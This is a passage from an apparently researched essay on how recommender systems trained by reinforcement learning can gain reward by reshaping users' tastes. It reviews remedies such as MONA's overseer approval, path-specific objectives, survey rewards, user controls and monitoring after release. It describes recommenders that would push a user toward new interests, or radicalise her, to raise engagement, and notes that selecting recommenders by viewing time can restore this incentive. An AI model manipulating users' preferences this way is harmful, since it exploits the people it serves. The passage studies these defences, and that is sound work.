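Designers may want long-run results without long-horizon training. Mazoure, Mineiro and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, had a practical reason for this, since learning from a month of behaviour at once takes an enormous amount of data. Their algorithm counts the rewards from k steps, roughly one session, and then adds a bonus V for the state in which the session leaves the user:

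$$\sum_{m=0}^{k-1}\gamma^m r_{t+m} + \gamma^k V(x_{t+k})$$

The bonus is an estimate of future reward, learned from the logs of an earlier policy. In a simulated shop, the algorithm earned an average long-term reward of 0.33, compared with 0.08 for a standard reinforcement-learning method and −0.02 for a one-step learner. It also did best in a simulator based on 120,000 interactions from a live recommender, where the long-term goal was for people to renew a subscription.

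So training over a short horizon can improve long-term results, but it does so by adding long-run value back into the reward. The bonus is larger for a user who is likely to come back, whatever the reason. Mazoure and colleagues point out that with a perfect bonus, even a one-step learner would find the best long-run policy. For the invented user with ten steps to go, such a learner would value B at 6.5 and A at 6.2, so it would choose B and start to change her taste. They assume that preferences stay fixed and leave changing preferences to future work, so their results don't show how much this method would change people's preferences.

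*MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, offers a way to add foresight without giving the agent an incentive to exploit later rewards. The agent considers only the reward for its next action, but that reward includes an overseer's judgement of whether the action is a good idea in the long run. The overseer must not base this judgement on feedback about what happened after the action, since that would bring back the incentive.

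MONA is a general method for reinforcement-learning agents, but it could be applied to a recommender. An overseer could approve beginners' lessons for someone who has asked to learn chess, and disapprove of a run of inflammatory political videos. The reward would stay the same even if the inflammatory videos increased viewing a month later. But the recommender's foresight would be limited to the overseer's. With millions of videos, the overseer would probably have to be another model, and the platform would have to avoid retraining that model on engagement.

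### Leaving changed tastes out of the score

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, keep the long horizon but remove the reward that comes from changing the user. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what state it should be in and easy to cause harm by deliberately influencing it. Political beliefs are an example. A path-specific objective leaves out of the calculation the causal path that runs from a recommendation through the user's preferences to her later clicks. The designer chooses a default recommendation, estimates how tastes would evolve after it, and scores every candidate a as if tastes had evolved in that way:

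$$\text{score}(a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t \;\Big|\; \text{recommend } a,\ \text{tastes evolve as under the default}\Big]$$

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path would give 10, but someone is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective scores the short path as if the person were still there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path. A recommender trained this way would gain nothing by turning Nadia into a chess fan, but if her friends made her one, it would recommend chess.

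If the calculation freezes the invented user's taste at its present value, topic B is worth 0.3 per showing and topic A 0.5, however long the horizon. This is an advantage over the penalty, which a long enough horizon could outweigh.

A user's taste can still change by accident, as it can under a myopic recommender. Farquhar and colleagues therefore consider the method safe only when the delicate state is "stable", meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. In their example, the content that most interests a user, given her present view of the world, would also radicalise her, so a recommender could radicalise her without any incentive to do so.

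Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on the simulated news site of Krueger and colleagues. They kept ordinary training the same and changed only the score used to choose which of the 20 recommenders to copy. They calculated this score with users' interests either held at their starting values or moved along a default course. Over 100 runs, interests drifted more slowly than without the change, and accuracy was about the same. The extra calculation added less than 15% to the training time.

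The drift slowed but did not stop, and even completely random recommendations caused some drift. Context swapping, the earlier remedy that moves recommenders between groups of users, reduced drift at first but led to more by the end. None of the recommenders was trained on a long horizon, so the experiment shows only that the method can weaken an incentive that comes from selection.

The method would be harder to use on a live service than in a simulator, where researchers can set users' interests to any value. On a live service, nobody can observe what Nadia would have clicked after a chess lesson if the lesson hadn't changed her taste. Experiments alone can't identify such effects beyond a single step, so a platform would need to rely on a user model like Carroll and colleagues' and accept its errors.

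Someone must also decide what counts as delicate. The news-site test protected users' interests but not their loyalty to the site, on the view that building loyalty through good service is fine. But a compulsive viewer could regret her growing habit of coming back.

### Rewards from surveys and stated goals

Platforms have made the most progress with surveys. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook asks a random sample of viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a video matches their interests. Few videos get a rating, so Facebook trains a model to predict the rating for any user and video. The ranking system then modestly boosts videos with high predicted ratings and demotes those with low ones.

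Meta's earlier rule of thumb was right 48.3% of the time when it identified a video as a true interest, compared with 63.2% for the new model. In live tests with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. People's answers can evidently improve a feed without reducing engagement. The tests did not measure whether anyone's tastes changed.

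How well survey answers predict whether users will return depends on the question. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared three questions using about 200,000 responses from a large social media platform. One asked how likely people were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Adding the answers to a model that predicted whether users would come back the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Adding answers to "Was this video worth your time?" made no significant difference.

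The team then used the question about returning in its ranking system. In a 14-day experiment, sessions per user rose by 0.03% and "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6%. Bakhshi and colleagues say their results do not establish any longer-run value to users. Their comparison also suggests that if a platform chooses survey questions by how well they predict return visits, it will drop the one about whether the time was well spent, and its survey reward will become another measure of engagement.

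Surveys do not remove the incentive to change people, because survey answers, like clicks, reflect the user's taste at that moment. A long-horizon recommender trained on survey answers could still get more reward by turning Nadia into a chess fan. Both Meta and Bakhshi and colleagues add predicted answers to each video's ranking score separately, which does not in itself reward planning. The incentive would return if a platform summed predicted answers over weeks.

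A goal that the user states in advance is a firmer reference point. *Bonsai* (2025) is about feeds that follow users' explicit goals. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reorders posts from a person's Twitter feed according to values they reported in a survey. Participants saw this feed next to the engagement-ranked one, with twenty posts in each, and tried to pick the one based on a value they held strongly. This tests whether people can recognise their values in a feed, but not how months of using such a feed would affect them.

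A recommender would earn no extra reward by changing Nadia's tastes in February if its reward depended only on how well each video fit a goal she wrote down in January. The incentive to change them could return when she revised the goal, because the videos she had watched could influence what she wrote. If she never revised it, the service would keep recommending videos for a goal she might no longer have.

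### Controls in the user's hands

Many services let people mark a video as "not interested" or ask for more of a topic, but few people use these controls. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tested whether prompting people would help. Their browser extension for YouTube Shorts lets users describe what they want to see more of or avoid. While they watch, it asks whether videos fit the description and suggests new preferences based on their behaviour. It then adds and removes videos, and sends YouTube simulated viewing signals to steer the recommender.

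Fifteen people took part for ten days. Some used the full extension, which included prompts, and the others used a version without prompts that they had to operate on their own initiative. People with prompts refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for people without. Videos that users wanted to see made up 49.3% of the feed with prompts and 20.3% without. Some participants without prompts forgot the extension was there.

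The difference is large, but the study was very small, and the prompts also influence users. When the extension detects that a user has watched several video-game clips and disliked the last one, it may suggest avoiding video games. This suggestion may reflect a wish she already had or give her a new one. Barua and colleagues count such reflection by users as a benefit, and the prompt is at least more visible to her than a gradual change in her feed.

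*Tasteply* (Choi and Lee, 2026) gives users of the social network Bluesky a map on which each point stands for a taste that applies in a particular situation, such as browsing for fun or researching for work. Moving the cursor between points blends their tastes. Five researchers tried it for 15 minutes each. One complained that on ordinary services, a brief interest in a niche subject kept coming back in unrelated sessions. Another suggested that a click should update only the tastes in use at that moment. In a recurrent recommender, this would mean keeping several user states for each person, so that an evening of partisan videos would not affect their cooking feed.

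People can also protect themselves by ignoring recommendations. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh show mathematically that, under certain conditions, users who adjust how much they ignore recommendations can reach a point where the recommendations no longer directly affect their opinions.

None of these controls changes what the platform's recommender is trained to do. They help most when a person knows what she wants and notices that her feed has moved away from it. A slow change in her tastes is harder to catch because she may like the new feed and see nothing to correct.

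### Following users after release

Forecasts can be wrong and users may not notice a change, so a platform should also measure what happens after release, including the effects of protective measures. The Chinese bedtime campaign described earlier raised the late-night viewing it was meant to reduce, and Luo and colleagues found that total use of the platform also rose by 2.18% during the campaign week. They conclude that platforms should judge such measures over longer periods and across the whole system.

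A platform could keep a random group of users on the old policy and compare them each month with users on the new one. Engagement alone would not be enough to measure changes in preferences, so both groups would also need the same-slate test described earlier. The platform could then compare the measured change with the change its user model had forecast. If the two differed, the platform would know the model was unreliable before using it to approve another policy.

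Since averages can hide large changes in a few people, the platform should also look for small groups whose tastes are changing quickly. It could break down the results by age or initial interests, much as Wang and colleagues break down engagement at Pinterest by how active users are. Outside researchers could check the results where the law gives them access to data.

How the platform chooses between recommenders also affects the incentive to change users' tastes. Suppose it runs ten myopic recommenders for a month and keeps the one with the most viewing. If one of them happened to build tastes that led people to watch more, the platform would probably keep that one. Selecting this way would restore the month-long incentive that the designers had removed from training, much as selection made myopic learners cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. The platform could instead keep the recommender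 whose users changed least on the same-slate test. That would select against recommenders that cultivate profitable tastes, but also against one that had introduced people to music they came to love.
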